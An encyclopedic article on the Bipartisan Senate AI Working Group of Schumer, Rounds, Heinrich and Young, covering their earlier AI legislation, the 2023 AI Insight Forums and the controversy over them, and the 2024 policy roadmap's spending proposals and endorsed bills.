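# The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group of Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young

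## The four senators and their AI work before 2023

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group was an informal group of four United States senators who led the Senate's response to artificial intelligence in 2023 and 2024. Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat and then majority leader, formed it in May 2023 with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Over the summer of 2023 they held three briefings for other senators, and from September to December they hosted nine closed meetings with invited experts, called the AI Insight Forums. On 15 May 2024 they published a 31-page policy roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, with recommendations for the Senate's committees to turn into bills.

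Young had cosponsored an AI bill in 2017, and Heinrich had been writing AI bills since 2019. Rounds knew the subject from defence work, and Schumer had come to it through a large science and industry bill. Together they had got a fair number of AI provisions into law, but almost all of these concerned federal research money and the government's own use of AI rather than rules for private companies.

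### How a bill gets through the Senate

The majority leader heads the larger party in the Senate and decides which bills reach the floor for a vote. A bill normally goes first to a committee of jurisdiction, which has authority to write and amend bills on its subject. AI has no committee of its own. Commerce handles most science and technology bills, Armed Services handles military uses, and several other committees can claim jurisdiction over some part of the subject.

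Any senator can prolong debate on a bill, and ending debate takes 60 of the 100 votes, so in practice most bills need 60 votes. In 2023 the Democrats and the independents who sided with them held 51 seats, so an AI bill they all supported would still have needed nine Republican votes. It would also have needed a majority in the House of Representatives, which the Republicans controlled.

Congress funds a federal programme in two steps. It first passes an authorization, a law that permits the programme and often names a sum for it, and later passes an appropriation, a law that provides the money. Congress regularly authorizes more than it appropriates. In the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), for example, the programme of AI research institutes is "subject to the availability of funds appropriated for this purpose", so the institutes get nothing until a separate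 spending law funds them.

A caucus is a voluntary association of members who share an interest. Unlike a committee, it cannot amend a bill or vote to send one to the floor. Its members introduce bills in their own names, and those bills go to the committees like any others. When senators credit a caucus with a law, they mean that some of its members sponsored or promoted the bill.

### Heinrich and the Senate AI Caucus

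Heinrich trained as an engineer and represents a state with two large national laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia. His partner on AI was Rob Portman, a Republican from Ohio. Portman recalled in Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer* that Heinrich used to chat to him about AI on the Senate floor during votes. The two launched the Senate AI Caucus on 13 March 2019, according to Aviation Week's *Two U.S. Senators Create Artificial Intelligence Caucus*. President Trump had signed an executive order on AI research a month earlier, and the House AI caucus dated from 2017.

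MeriTalk reported at the launch that one of the caucus's main purposes was to connect members and their staff with AI experts from companies, universities and federal agencies. Democrats Brian Schatz and Gary Peters and Republicans Cory Gardner and Joni Ernst joined the caucus. In *Written Statement of Senator Rob Portman*, from December 2023, Portman attributed its founding to the Senate's lack of in-house expertise and leadership on AI, and to a worry that other countries would get ahead while Congress failed to understand the technology.

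Heinrich introduced his first large AI bill, the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act (S. 1558), on 21 May 2019, with Portman and Schatz as cosponsors. It would have had the President set up a national research initiative with three bodies: a coordination office, a committee of federal agencies to write a five-year strategic plan, and an advisory committee on which the AI industry could hold at most half the seats. The bill's headline figure of $2.2 billion covered five years of funding at up to $440 million a year: $300 million for the Department of Energy, $40 million for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and $20 million for each of up to five research centres supported by the National Science Foundation (NSF) (Bill Sponsor, *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act*, 2019).

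The bill never left the Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* lists it as dead. Heinrich then filed the whole of S. 1558 as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2020, according to his office's *Heinrich Files Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as Amendment to Defense Bill*. The NDAA is an annual defence bill, and members attach other bills to it because it nearly always passes. In making his case, Heinrich partly cited China, which he accused of using AI for mass surveillance of the Uighurs and whose standards he did not want other countries to adopt. The initiative did not become law that year.

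It did a year later, though the text came mostly from the House. In March 2020 the leaders of the House Science Committee, Eddie Bernice Johnson and Frank Lucas, introduced a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, H.R. 6216. According to the House Science Committee's *Chairwoman Johnson and Ranking Member Lucas Applaud Passage of AI Initiative* (2020), Representative Kendra Horn then offered an amendment based on that bill when the House Armed Services Committee was working on the fiscal 2021 NDAA. The Senate's version of the NDAA had nothing equivalent, according to the Computing Research Association's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act Inches Closer to Passage* (2020). For some months it was unclear whether the provision would survive negotiations between the two chambers, but it did. Trump vetoed the NDAA for reasons unrelated to AI (he wanted to repeal a legal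 protection for online companies and objected to renaming military bases), and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021.

Heinrich's office describes the result, in Office of Senator Martin Heinrich's *Heinrich Convenes First Bipartisan Senate AI Insight Forum*, as a "modified version" of his own bill. This is fair as a description of the design. The law has the coordination office, the committee of agencies, the advisory committee and the research centres, all of which were in S. 1558 ten months before Johnson and Lucas introduced theirs. A Senate aide also told Nextgov, in *New Session Sparks New Priorities for Senate AI Caucus*, that the caucus had worked closely with the House Science Committee for many months. As a description of the text it is generous, since the Computing Research Association found the final provision little changed from what the House had passed. The sums also differ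 a good deal:

| Agency | Heinrich's 2019 bill, over five years | The 2021 law, over five years |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | $500 million | $4.796 billion |
| Department of Energy | $1.5 billion | $1.15 billion |
| NIST | $200 million | $390 million |
| Total | $2.2 billion | about $6.3 billion |

The totals are not fully comparable, because Heinrich's NSF figure covers only the research centres, while the law's covers AI research at the agency generally. The law only authorized these amounts, and Congress still had to provide the money in yearly spending bills. NSF estimated that it had spent $510 million on AI in 2020, according to HealthExec's *Mega dollars, major support forthcoming for AI R&D*. Congress would have had to nearly double that to reach the authorized level.

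### The NAIRR Task Force

The same defence law contained a second Heinrich and Portman bill, on computing power for AI research, a cause that three of the working group's four members later shared. Training and testing large AI systems takes more computing power than most universities can afford, so academic researchers were falling behind those at a few companies. In March 2020 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up to advise it on AI and defence, recommended shared federal infrastructure for researchers. Heinrich and Portman introduced the National AI Research Resource Task Force Act on 4 June. Nextgov's *Congress Inches Closer to Creating a National Cloud for AI Research* (2020) reports that Horn's amendment added the bill to the House NDAA the next month, with support from more than 20 companies and universities, including Google,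 Microsoft, NVIDIA and Stanford.

The law set up a task force to study whether a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) was feasible and advisable, and to propose a plan for creating it. The task force was to have twelve members, four each from federal agencies, universities and private organizations. Under the U.S. Code, its plan had to name an agency to run the resource and cover how to govern it, what computing and data it needed, how to get high-quality government data to researchers, and how to handle security, privacy and civil rights. The plan also had to cover how to fund the resource over time, possibly with private partners. An interim report was due within a year of the members' appointment and a final one six months after that.

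The task force started in June 2021 and held 11 public meetings before it reported in January 2023, according to the White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023). Its plan would cost $2.6 billion over six years, according to Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023). There was still no law to carry out the plan, and in July 2023 Heinrich, Young, Rounds and the Democrat Cory Booker introduced the CREATE AI Act to do so.

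The bill that became law over Trump's veto created the task force to study the NAIRR, not the NAIRR itself. Accounts of this history tend to confuse the two. Portman, for example, wrote in 2023 that Trump had signed the NAIRR into law.

### The caucus's 15 laws

By the time the working group formed, the caucus had a number that its members liked to give. Office of Senator Martin Heinrich's *Artificial Intelligence Caucus* puts it at 15 bills made law since 2019. That page names five of them, and Portman's statement adds three more. Most of the eight did not pass as laws of their own:

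| Bill | What it did | How it became law |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Forces Digital Advantage Act | Provisions on AI training in the military | Two sections of the fiscal 2020 NDAA |
| Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act | Set up the national research initiative | Five sections of the fiscal 2021 NDAA |
| National AI Research Resource Task Force Act | Set up the NAIRR Task Force | One section of the fiscal 2021 NDAA |
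| Deepfake Report Act | Yearly federal assessment of the threat from faked video, audio and images | One section of the fiscal 2021 NDAA |
| AI for the Armed Forces Act | AI training for the military, as the NSCAI had proposed | Two sections of the fiscal 2021 NDAA |
| AI in Government Act | First rules for federal agencies' own use of AI, and a centre to help them | Part of the omnibus spending law of December 2020 |
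| AI for the Military Act | AI education for junior officers and defence leaders | One section of the fiscal 2022 NDAA |
| AI Training Act | AI training for officials who buy technology for the government | A law of its own, in 2022 |

So six of the eight passed as part of a defence law, one as part of a spending law, and one on its own. The caucus does not name the other seven, which makes the total hard to check. The total is best read as a count of provisions, and crediting them to the caucus is generous because individual senators sponsored them. For instance, Heinrich was not among the four senators who introduced the AI in Government Act in 2019; Data Coalition (2019) lists them as Portman, Schatz, Gardner and Kamala Harris.

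The Senate aide who spoke to Nextgov in early 2021 called the use of the NDAA and the omnibus partly a "symptom of gridlock", though many of the bills also had a national security side that made the defence law a reasonable place for them. Congress felt it had to pass the NDAA and the omnibus, so hardly any of the AI provisions needed to win 60 votes on their own. They were also the easier part of AI policy. Portman wrote that the laws of those years promoted research and set rules for the government's use of AI, but not the private sector's. He thought the argument over whether to regulate AI systems beyond existing law was only beginning in 2023.

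Portman also thought in 2021 that there was no Republican or Democratic position on AI. The caucus's membership gives that view some support, since both parties were well represented as it grew from eight senators at the start of 2021 to 14 by September 2023. Heinrich recalled in *Heinrich named leader in TIME AI 100*, published by his Senate office, that after ChatGPT and similar tools appeared, legislators outside the caucus began asking him for meetings to learn what it was and what they needed to know.

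### Rounds

When Portman retired at the start of 2023, Rounds took his place as co-chair of the caucus. Rounds had been the top Republican on the Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee since its creation in 2017, and he told The Hill (2023) that his interest in AI began there, with work on detecting cyberattacks. Daniel Lerner, a former committee aide who worked with him on the subcommittee, told Bloomberg Government that Rounds would make himself available for hours to dig into a problem.

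Rounds also gives a personal reason. His wife, Jean, had cancer and died in 2021. Some of her treatments drew on AI and used tools that had not existed two years earlier, and he credits them with extending her life by about five months. In 2023 he gave this as his reason for expecting AI to save lives within months or years. It fits his position in the group, where he wanted federal investment in AI for health care, transport and energy. He also wanted to keep AI development in the United States and make it harder for rival powers to develop AI.

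### Young, Schumer and the CHIPS and Science Act

Young was the first of the four to sponsor a bill on AI. In December 2017, he and two Democrats, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey, introduced the FUTURE of AI Act (Fundamentally Understanding the Usability and Realistic Evolution). It would have put the Department of Commerce in charge of federal AI policy and required it to appoint an advisory committee, which would have had 18 months to make recommendations on the workforce, privacy, innovation and bias. The federal government had no AI policy at that point, as Young's office noted in *Young Introduces Bill to Promote and Understand the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Young told a conference in 2018 that members of Congress lacked the knowledge to deal with everything AI raised. "I like a measure of humility from our legislators," he added, according to GeekWire.

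The bill died in the Commerce Committee, and the three senators introduced it again in 2020. The next year, the fiscal 2021 NDAA created a national advisory committee under the Secretary of Commerce. Heinrich's S. 1558 would have given the Secretary's role to the director of the NSF, so the law was closer to Young's bill on this point, though it may not have been based on it.

Young's work with Schumer began with a much larger bill, the Endless Frontier Act, which they introduced in May 2020, when Schumer was minority leader. Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher sponsored it in the House. The bill proposed $100 billion over five years for a new technology directorate at the NSF, whose annual budget was then $8.3 billion, and another $10 billion for technology hubs in regions that were not yet centres of innovation. The directorate would focus on at most ten fields, with AI and machine learning first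 on the initial list. Ambrose (2020) reported in *Lawmakers Propose Dramatic Expansion of NSF to Boost US Technology* that the sponsors cited competition with China and the pandemic as reasons for the bill. Arden Bement, who directed the NSF from 2004 to 2010, called the new directorate a mistake because he thought applied research belonged with agencies that had a specific mission. France Córdova, who had just finished her term as director, disagreed, saying that basic and applied research had grown together since the NSF's founding.

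Schumer became majority leader in January 2021, which gave him control of the floor. The next month he announced that the bill would be the "centerpiece" of a wider package on competition with China, as Ambrose reported. Over a year and a half, negotiators cut and reworked the package into the CHIPS and Science Act, which the Senate passed by 64 votes to 33 and which became law on 9 August 2022. One section dealt with NIST's work on safe and trustworthy AI. The act funded subsidies for chip factories, but it authorized most of the additional money for federal science without funding it, and the working group requested the unfunded part in its 2024 roadmap.

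Young was the Republican whom Schumer relied on to get the CHIPS law through. Margaret McCarthy of the Information Technology Industry Council, a technology trade group, told Bloomberg Government that he had played a "crucial role during the 11th hour" by securing the investments in science and technology. Young later said he came into the working group through the ties to Schumer and technology leaders that he had formed through CHIPS. He also sat on the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had created in the fiscal 2022 NDAA. In 2023 he said that one of the scariest things he had learned was that someone could use AI to develop a lethal biological weapon. Though he had a strong interest in American competitiveness, he said this risk was a reason to accept some regulation.

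Schumer had less of a record on AI itself. He does not appear on the caucus's list of members, and AI was one of ten fields in the Endless Frontier Act. But he had just succeeded with CHIPS, which came out of talks between the parties and hundreds of discussions with industry experts, advocates and officials. China was the reason to hurry, and the bill cleared 60 votes. Schumer had also used CHIPS to seek an innovation hub for New York, and he hoped for the same from AI. In April 2023 he pledged to develop bipartisan AI legislation, and he took much the same approach, again with Young as a partner.

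Observers, and to some extent the senators, doubted that the method would work for AI. Congress had refined its semiconductor legislation for years before CHIPS passed, but Young told Bloomberg Government that AI "hit most of us like a big bang". Congress was also more divided than in 2022, when Democrats held both chambers. It had a crowded agenda and an election year coming, and its past attempts to regulate technology had mostly failed. The technology was changing quickly, and the senators conceded that they might have to proceed in small steps instead of passing one sweeping law.

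A more important difference than timing was that CHIPS gave companies money, which they were glad to have. An AI law on the scale Schumer had in mind would also have to restrict what companies could do, and neither CHIPS nor any of the caucus's eight named laws had required 60 senators to agree on such restrictions.

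## How the group formed and shared the work

Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, testified to a Senate panel on 16 May 2023 and asked Congress to regulate AI. According to Bloomberg Government, Rounds, Young and Heinrich had agreed to join Schumer before Altman testified, and the four first met in the majority leader's office the day after the hearing. New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) reported that they agreed any plan had to be bipartisan and could not take too long.

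Small bipartisan groups were a common way to reach 60 votes. Axios' *Bipartisan Senate group looks to tackle AI legislation* lists infrastructure, Covid aid and election reform as subjects they had recently worked on. Fortune (2024) noted that it was less usual for the majority leader to take up an issue like this himself. Portman, who approved of the group, told Bloomberg Government that he couldn't call it normal.

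### Why the group worked outside the committees

A bill from any one committee would have covered only part of AI. According to MeriTalk, the four senators later wrote in their roadmap of the "cross-jurisdictional nature" of AI policy and urged the committees to work closely together on it.

Schumer gave other reasons in a speech on 21 June 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank (transcript in CSIS, 2023). He said Congress had a long history of legislating on labour, health care and defence but was almost starting from scratch on AI. That was true of rules for companies, but less so of research and the government's own use of AI. He also thought hearings were too slow. Senators ask questions for five minutes each, often on unrelated points, and he expected AI to have changed by the time Congress acted on what it had heard.

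The group had no more formal power than a caucus, and Schumer said the committees had to remain the "key drivers" of the response. A week before the speech, he had asked each committee chair to look for areas of agreement with the committee's top Republican. Rounds told Axios in May that the group was "not taking ownership of the concept" and was offering a way to bring different proposals together. He suggested a wide-ranging bill like the NDAA. Don Beyer, a House Democrat from Virginia, thought Congress was more likely to pass separate bills on issues such as bias and privacy, because comprehensive bills are hard to pass.

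The senators moved partway towards Beyer's view. In June Schumer was still aiming for comprehensive legislation, though he warned that success was not guaranteed. By December he no longer expected to legislate in every area, and Rounds spoke of "five or six" bills without naming them, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*. Rounds said the group was holding back because claiming "pride of ownership" at the start would make it harder to get the committees to accept the four senators' ideas and work on them.

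### The SAFE Innovation Framework

Schumer used the CSIS speech to announce the SAFE Innovation Framework, his statement of aims for AI legislation. He called innovation the "North Star" of the policy, and argued that people would not accept AI, and its development would slow, unless they thought it was safe. The letters of SAFE stand for four further aims:

- **Security** covered both national security and jobs. Schumer wanted to keep foreign adversaries and domestic extremists from misusing AI, and to protect workers whose jobs it might eliminate.
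- **Accountability** was about companies' conduct, such as tracking children, exploiting people with addictions, racial bias in hiring, and using artists' and writers' work without credit or payment.
- **Foundations** meant democratic institutions, above all elections. Schumer feared that campaigns would use convincing fake footage of candidates as early as 2024.
- **Explainability** meant that users should be able to find out, in simple terms, why an AI system gave a particular answer and where the answer came from.

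He thought explainability might be the hardest of these, since even experts often could not say why a system had produced an answer. He wanted to require companies to develop a way to explain answers, but without making them reveal their algorithms, and he left it to companies and experts to work out how.

The framework was a list of aims and questions with no bill text. Schumer asked, for instance, how much the government should spend to encourage innovation and whether it needed to intervene at all to encourage it. He had spoken to more than a hundred developers, executives, scientists and advocates before announcing the framework. He presented it as his own work, calling it "my framework and my vision for congressional action," but hoped the group would continue to collaborate.

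### Meetings, briefings and forums

Bloomberg Government reported in September 2023 that the four senators were meeting almost weekly, over coffee in Schumer's office or by phone, but Senator Martin Heinrich's office said they had met every couple of weeks since June. Bloomberg's figure may be higher because it included phone calls. Heinrich's office said the meetings let the senators talk candidly about their interests and concerns and plan for the forums.

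Their first joint step was a letter to the other senators announcing three senators-only briefings (Schumer, Young and colleagues, 2023). The first would cover what AI could do at the time, and the second how it might develop over the next decade and how the United States could keep its lead. The third was classified and dealt with how the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and foreign adversaries were using AI. It was the first classified briefing for all senators solely on AI, according to the roadmap as quoted in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024).

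Academics, defence officials and government officials spoke at the briefings. Rounds told Bloomberg Government that the aim was to make senators comfortable with AI, so that it was "not a boogeyman". In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Vital All-Senators Briefing On Artificial Intelligence*, Schumer reported a strong turnout from both parties at the first briefing. Raw Story reported that Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, missed all three.

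The nine AI Insight Forums followed, from 13 September to 6 December. Schumer had announced them in the CSIS speech as a way of "doing years of work in a matter of months", with AI developers, critics, workers and national security experts meeting together. He said in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight Forum* that more than 60 senators came to the first forum to hear 22 guests, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates.

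Far fewer senators came to the later forums. Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries* reports that mostly staff attended the third and fourth because the Senate was voting that day, and one speaker estimated that about ten senators besides the hosts came to the fourth. Miller's (2023) *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* lists only two other senators at the eighth forum, on catastrophic risks, and five at the ninth, on national security. The series probably taught the four hosts and Senate staff a lot, but after the first day it reached few other senators directly.

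### The forum rules and the objections to them

The group closed the forums to the press and the public. At the first forum, each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, and then Schumer and Rounds led a discussion, according to *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others about whether to regulate AI* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023). Only the four hosts could ask questions, and other senators could not make remarks. A schedule obtained by Axios (2023) described this and later forums as "a dialogue between experts rather than a traditional committee hearing or briefing". Schumer wanted the guests to talk to one another and look for consensus while senators and staff "just listen", according to VentureBeat.

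Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat in Schumer's own leadership team, was one of the main critics. "The people of Massachusetts did not send me here not to ask questions," she told Raw Story. She argued that the Senate already had a suitable forum in its hearings, where senators can press witnesses, who sometimes testify under oath. According to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023), she said that if technology billionaires wanted to lobby for rules that protected their near-monopolies, they could do it in public.

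Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". Michigan Public (2023) reported that Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, did not understand why the group had shut out the public but found the meeting helpful. Lummis guessed that the ban on questions was a courtesy to spare famous guests from being challenged. She was also impressed by the meeting, where she learned for the first time that algorithms could reinforce discrimination.

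Outside groups had started objecting before the forums began. In June the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which assesses national AI policies, wrote to Schumer that Congress should work in the open. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, another research group, objected to the guest list. She estimated the combined wealth of the people in the room at $550 billion and doubted that they could represent the public.

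Young called Warren's and Hawley's criticism "unhelpful" and asked whom they would add to the list. Rounds said that the 20 or more guests competed with one another and held different views. Schumer pointed to the labour and civil rights leaders among them. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher on algorithmic bias and the only academic invited to the first forum, agreed that the organisers had taken care to balance the guests. Bernie Sanders, usually a critic of large corporations, and Ted Cruz, the top Republican on the Commerce Committee, both thought it reasonable to hear from the executives.

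These replies dealt with the guest list more than with the secrecy or the ban on questions. Schumer's case against hearings is the closest to a defence of the ban, since questions from 60 senators would have left the guests little time to debate one another, but it does not explain why the public could not watch. Schumer told reporters after the first forum that later ones might be open, according to Axios (2023), but all nine were private. Miller had to reconstruct much of what happened from written statements and interviews with participants.

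The companies still testified in public outside the forums. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who was working with Hawley on a licensing plan for AI, led a hearing with Microsoft's president the day before the first forum. The Senate was due to have held around a dozen AI hearings by the end of that week.

Warren also complained to Raw Story that senators were not "bumping against each other" on any of the issues. This was a more serious criticism given the group's purpose, because an AI bill would need senators of both parties to find out where they agreed, and at the forums most of them could only listen.

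### Who did what

The four senators do not appear to have published any division of subjects among themselves. Their statements, the bills they sponsored and the staff they assigned to AI suggest that they divided the work fairly loosely.

Schumer picked the other three members, announced the forums and put together the guest lists. He also controlled the Senate floor. He sounded out the House speaker, Kevin McCarthy, and described him as encouraging about bipartisan work on AI.

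Rounds was the more visible of the group's two Republicans. He led the first forum with Schumer, while Heinrich and Young helped to organise it, according to News From The States' *U.S. Senate to examine AI’s wide-ranging impact, Schumer and Rounds say*. His main subjects were defence and health. When the group published its roadmap, he justified its spending by pointing to possible treatments for cancer and chronic illness, and to weapons that might help the country avoid a war.

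Heinrich brought his technical training and his caucus to the group, and he led on research. He was the first sponsor of the CREATE AI Act, according to LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023). For the wider legislation, he wanted to identify proposals that already had bipartisan support and combine them into a package.

Young concentrated on American competitiveness and the danger of AI-designed biological weapons. He also acted as a check on regulation, telling reporters at the first forum that he was involved largely to make sure Congress acted, but no "more boldly or over-broadly than the circumstances require". He told Bloomberg Government that his strategy was to find out which existing laws applied to AI and then adapt the law where there were gaps. He also looked for ways to bring more senators into the effort.

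These subjects overlapped. Young, a former Marine, had discussed AI in warfare with the commandant of the Marine Corps around 2017, and Rounds cosponsored Heinrich's research bill.

### S. 3050, a bill from all four

The Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act (S. 3050) shows how the group could work together on a bill. Rounds introduced it on 17 October 2023 for himself, Schumer, Young and Heinrich, and it went to the Armed Services Committee. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Advancement Act of 2023* (2023), has four main provisions:

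| Subject | Who would act | What the bill required |
|---|---|---|
| AI in finance | Five federal financial regulators | A report from each within 90 days on gaps in its knowledge of AI, how the firms it regulates use AI, and whether it needs more powers or money |
| Bug bounties | The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer | A plan within 180 days for rewarding people who find flaws in the large AI models that the military adopts |
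| Military vulnerabilities | The same officer | A study within a year of risks to the privacy, security and accuracy of military AI, including the risks when several systems interact or act more independently |
| Data sharing | The Secretary of Defense | A report within 180 days on how to improve data quality and sharing across the department |

These requirements were modest. The officer had to develop the bug bounty programme if Congress provided the money, but could then decide whether to run it. The finance provision came closest to regulating companies, and it only required regulators to report what they knew and needed.

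The Senate had already passed the same four provisions in July as amendments to its version of the fiscal 2024 NDAA, under the label "AI, Group of Four", according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmakers pass AI ‘Group of Four’ amendments package in Senate NDAA*. *FY24 NDAA AI Tracker* (Kaushik, Alexander and Titus, 2023) lists them as sections 6096 to 6099 of that bill. Fox News reported that Rounds had worked on the bug bounty idea for more than a year. He also had his own bill on it, S. 2502. He said the amendment's proposals were based on an AI commission's report from the year before, and called them a "very simple first step".

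Rounds seems to have supplied at least part of the substance, in his own field of defence, and Schumer promoted it as majority leader. Schumer told the Senate in July that the managers of the defence bill (the NDAA) had included the amendment in their package (Congressional Record, 2023). The group was using the NDAA much as the AI caucus had before it.

AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act of 2023* (2023) records no action on the separate bill after its introduction. AIP lists three Democratic cosponsors, one more than the bill's original text names, so another Democrat probably joined later. The provisions could still become law, because they were also in the defence bill that the Senate and House had yet to negotiate.

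### Staff and outside-funded fellows

The aides who led on AI for the two Republicans had backgrounds that matched the subjects each senator took on. Rounds's lead aide was Dan Adelstein, his national security adviser since 2015, according to Axios. Young's were Lauren O'Brien, his legislative director, and Dan Cheever, who had handled his Commerce Committee work for nearly four years. Duncan Wright, a mathematician on a fellowship from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, helped Young's office research policy options and draft legislation.

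Other fellows caused a dispute. In October 2023 Politico reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, writes that Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related issue. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay such salaries.

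The money reached the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year placements. Open Philanthropy was Horizon's first funder and an early backer of OpenAI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Many of Politico's sources called the arrangement a conflict of interest, because a funder with ties to AI companies was paying people in the offices preparing rules for those companies. Critics also feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks from AI and away from more immediate rules for technology firms.

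Horizon later rejected this account of its role. It told the Washington Examiner (*Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*) that it did not "take or advance particular policy positions", that its fellows and donors held a range of political views, and that the host offices directed the fellows' work.

Lazzaro gives no example of a provision that one of these fellows wrote or changed. S. 3050 dealt mostly with defence, and only one of the nine forums was devoted to catastrophic risks, so the group's public work shows little sign that the fellows turned the group away from more immediate problems. But Horizon's reply does not fully answer the conflict-of-interest charge, because a senator's office can direct a fellow's work and still depend on that fellow to explain which risks matter and which proposals are practical.

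## What the 2024 roadmap said and how it was received

Between the last AI Insight Forum in December 2023 and the roadmap's publication in May 2024, the four senators gave up on a single comprehensive AI law and settled on a list of recommendations for Senate committees. Their firmest recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI. They mostly asked the committees to consider whether new rules for companies were needed.

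### From one bill to many

When the forums ended, Schumer told the guests that work would continue on "bipartisan, comprehensive legislation", though he warned that it might not cover every issue (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*). Seven weeks later, Young said it was "fair to say" that the Senate would produce several bills instead of one large law (The Washington Times, 2024). He said other senators had already written good bills, and the group did not want to duplicate or replace them.

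Little is known about how the roadmap was drafted. Young said that the four senators and their staff had taken notes at the forums and were "distilling those notes in readable fashion" to find subjects for legislation. Schumer's spokeswoman told The Hill that the senators and their staff had kept talking over the winter break. The published text does not credit any passage to a particular senator.

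On 28 February 2024 Young and Rounds visited the top Republican on every major committee to say that the findings were coming. Nextgov's *Senate committees to start marking up AI bills soon, senator says* (2024) reports that Young expected committees to start work on bills in March or April and the Senate to then bundle them into one package. Rounds, however, told an Axios event (2024) that the group was "not so much telling everybody what to do", and he expected AI provisions to pass as parts of the NDAA or spending bills.

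Rounds had hoped to publish the report in March. Axios (2024) reported that it was finished or nearly finished by early April, but the Senate's calendar was full and senators were competing to get their priorities included. Committee members and their staff were losing patience. One aide described the report as "a green light that is being delayed", and another source complained that the four senators were taking over the committees' territory.

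A week before the roadmap was published, Schumer said the Senate was "not going to wait to have one huge comprehensive plan", according to FedScoop's *Schumer says AI roadmap coming soon from Senate working group*. He explained why on the day of release, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*: "It's the committees that do the legislating. That's what's always happened around here." He added that some subjects would be ready sooner than others, and that he did not want to hold back the ones that were ready. He also told the New York Times that regulation was very hard "because AI is changing too quickly". In June 2023 he had cited the same speed of change to argue that ordinary hearings were too slow.

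Rounds told Communications Daily's *Senate Committees Take Lead After Schumer Wraps up AI Forums* (2024) that the intent "from day one" had been to hand over to the committees. He was partly right, since the group had always said that committees would write the bills. But Schumer had predicted a package within "months" in July 2023, according to Bloomberg Government, and the group dropped that plan. Politics probably explains much of the change. An election was six months away, and the new House speaker, Mike Johnson, had criticised the Biden administration for trying to regulate AI too closely. House members also preferred separate bills, according to Axios (2024).

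### The money

The recommendations take up 16 of the roadmap's 31 pages, under eight headings that match the subjects of the second to ninth forums. Michael Richards of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, counted more than 80 recommendations (Richards, 2024).

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group took its spending target from the NSCAI's final report of 2021. The NSCAI had estimated that federal agencies spent about $1 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2020, and proposed doubling that amount every year to reach $32 billion in fiscal 2026. *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes 'Emergency' R&D Surge* (Ambrose, 2024) reports that actual spending in fiscal 2023 was about $3 billion, of which only $1.8 billion was for work with AI at its core. The senators were therefore asking for roughly a tenfold increase. Because Congress had capped spending for the next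 two fiscal years, they proposed emergency appropriations to fill the gap.

Press accounts of the target differ. *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI* (Jalonick, 2024) described it as a total over three years, but the roadmap gives it as a yearly sum. The senators set no date for reaching it, saying only "as soon as possible".

The senators also did not divide the money among agencies. Their priorities for the emergency funding included the NAIRR, the US AI Safety Institute at NIST, and the parts of the CHIPS and Science Act that Congress had authorized but not funded. Some items, such as a backlog of repairs to NIST's buildings, had little to do with AI.

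For defence, the group listed many projects but gave no figure, asking only for funding "commensurate with the requirements needed" to deal with threats and opportunities. Schumer estimated at the press conference that defence spending would be "probably about as large as the non-defense". The NSCAI had proposed much less, $8 billion a year for the Defense Department's AI research by 2025, according to AIP. All four senators accepted that they would have to persuade colleagues to spend this much in an election year.

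### Bills the group endorsed

The senators named six pending bills, with varying degrees of commitment:

| Bill | What the endorsed part would do | How the group put it |
|---|---|---|
| CREATE AI Act (S. 2714) | Establish the NAIRR in law | Authorize the NAIRR "by passing" the bill |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178), section 202 | Fund prize competitions in AI | Fund programmes "such as those described" there |
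| AI Grand Challenges Act (S. 4236) | Fund prize competitions in AI | Fund programmes "such as those described" there |
| Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act (S. 3050), section 3 | Have financial regulators report on gaps in their knowledge and powers | "Supports" the section |
| Workforce Data for Analyzing and Tracking Automation Act (S. 2138) | Have the Bureau of Labor Statistics measure how automation affects jobs | "Is encouraged by" the bill |
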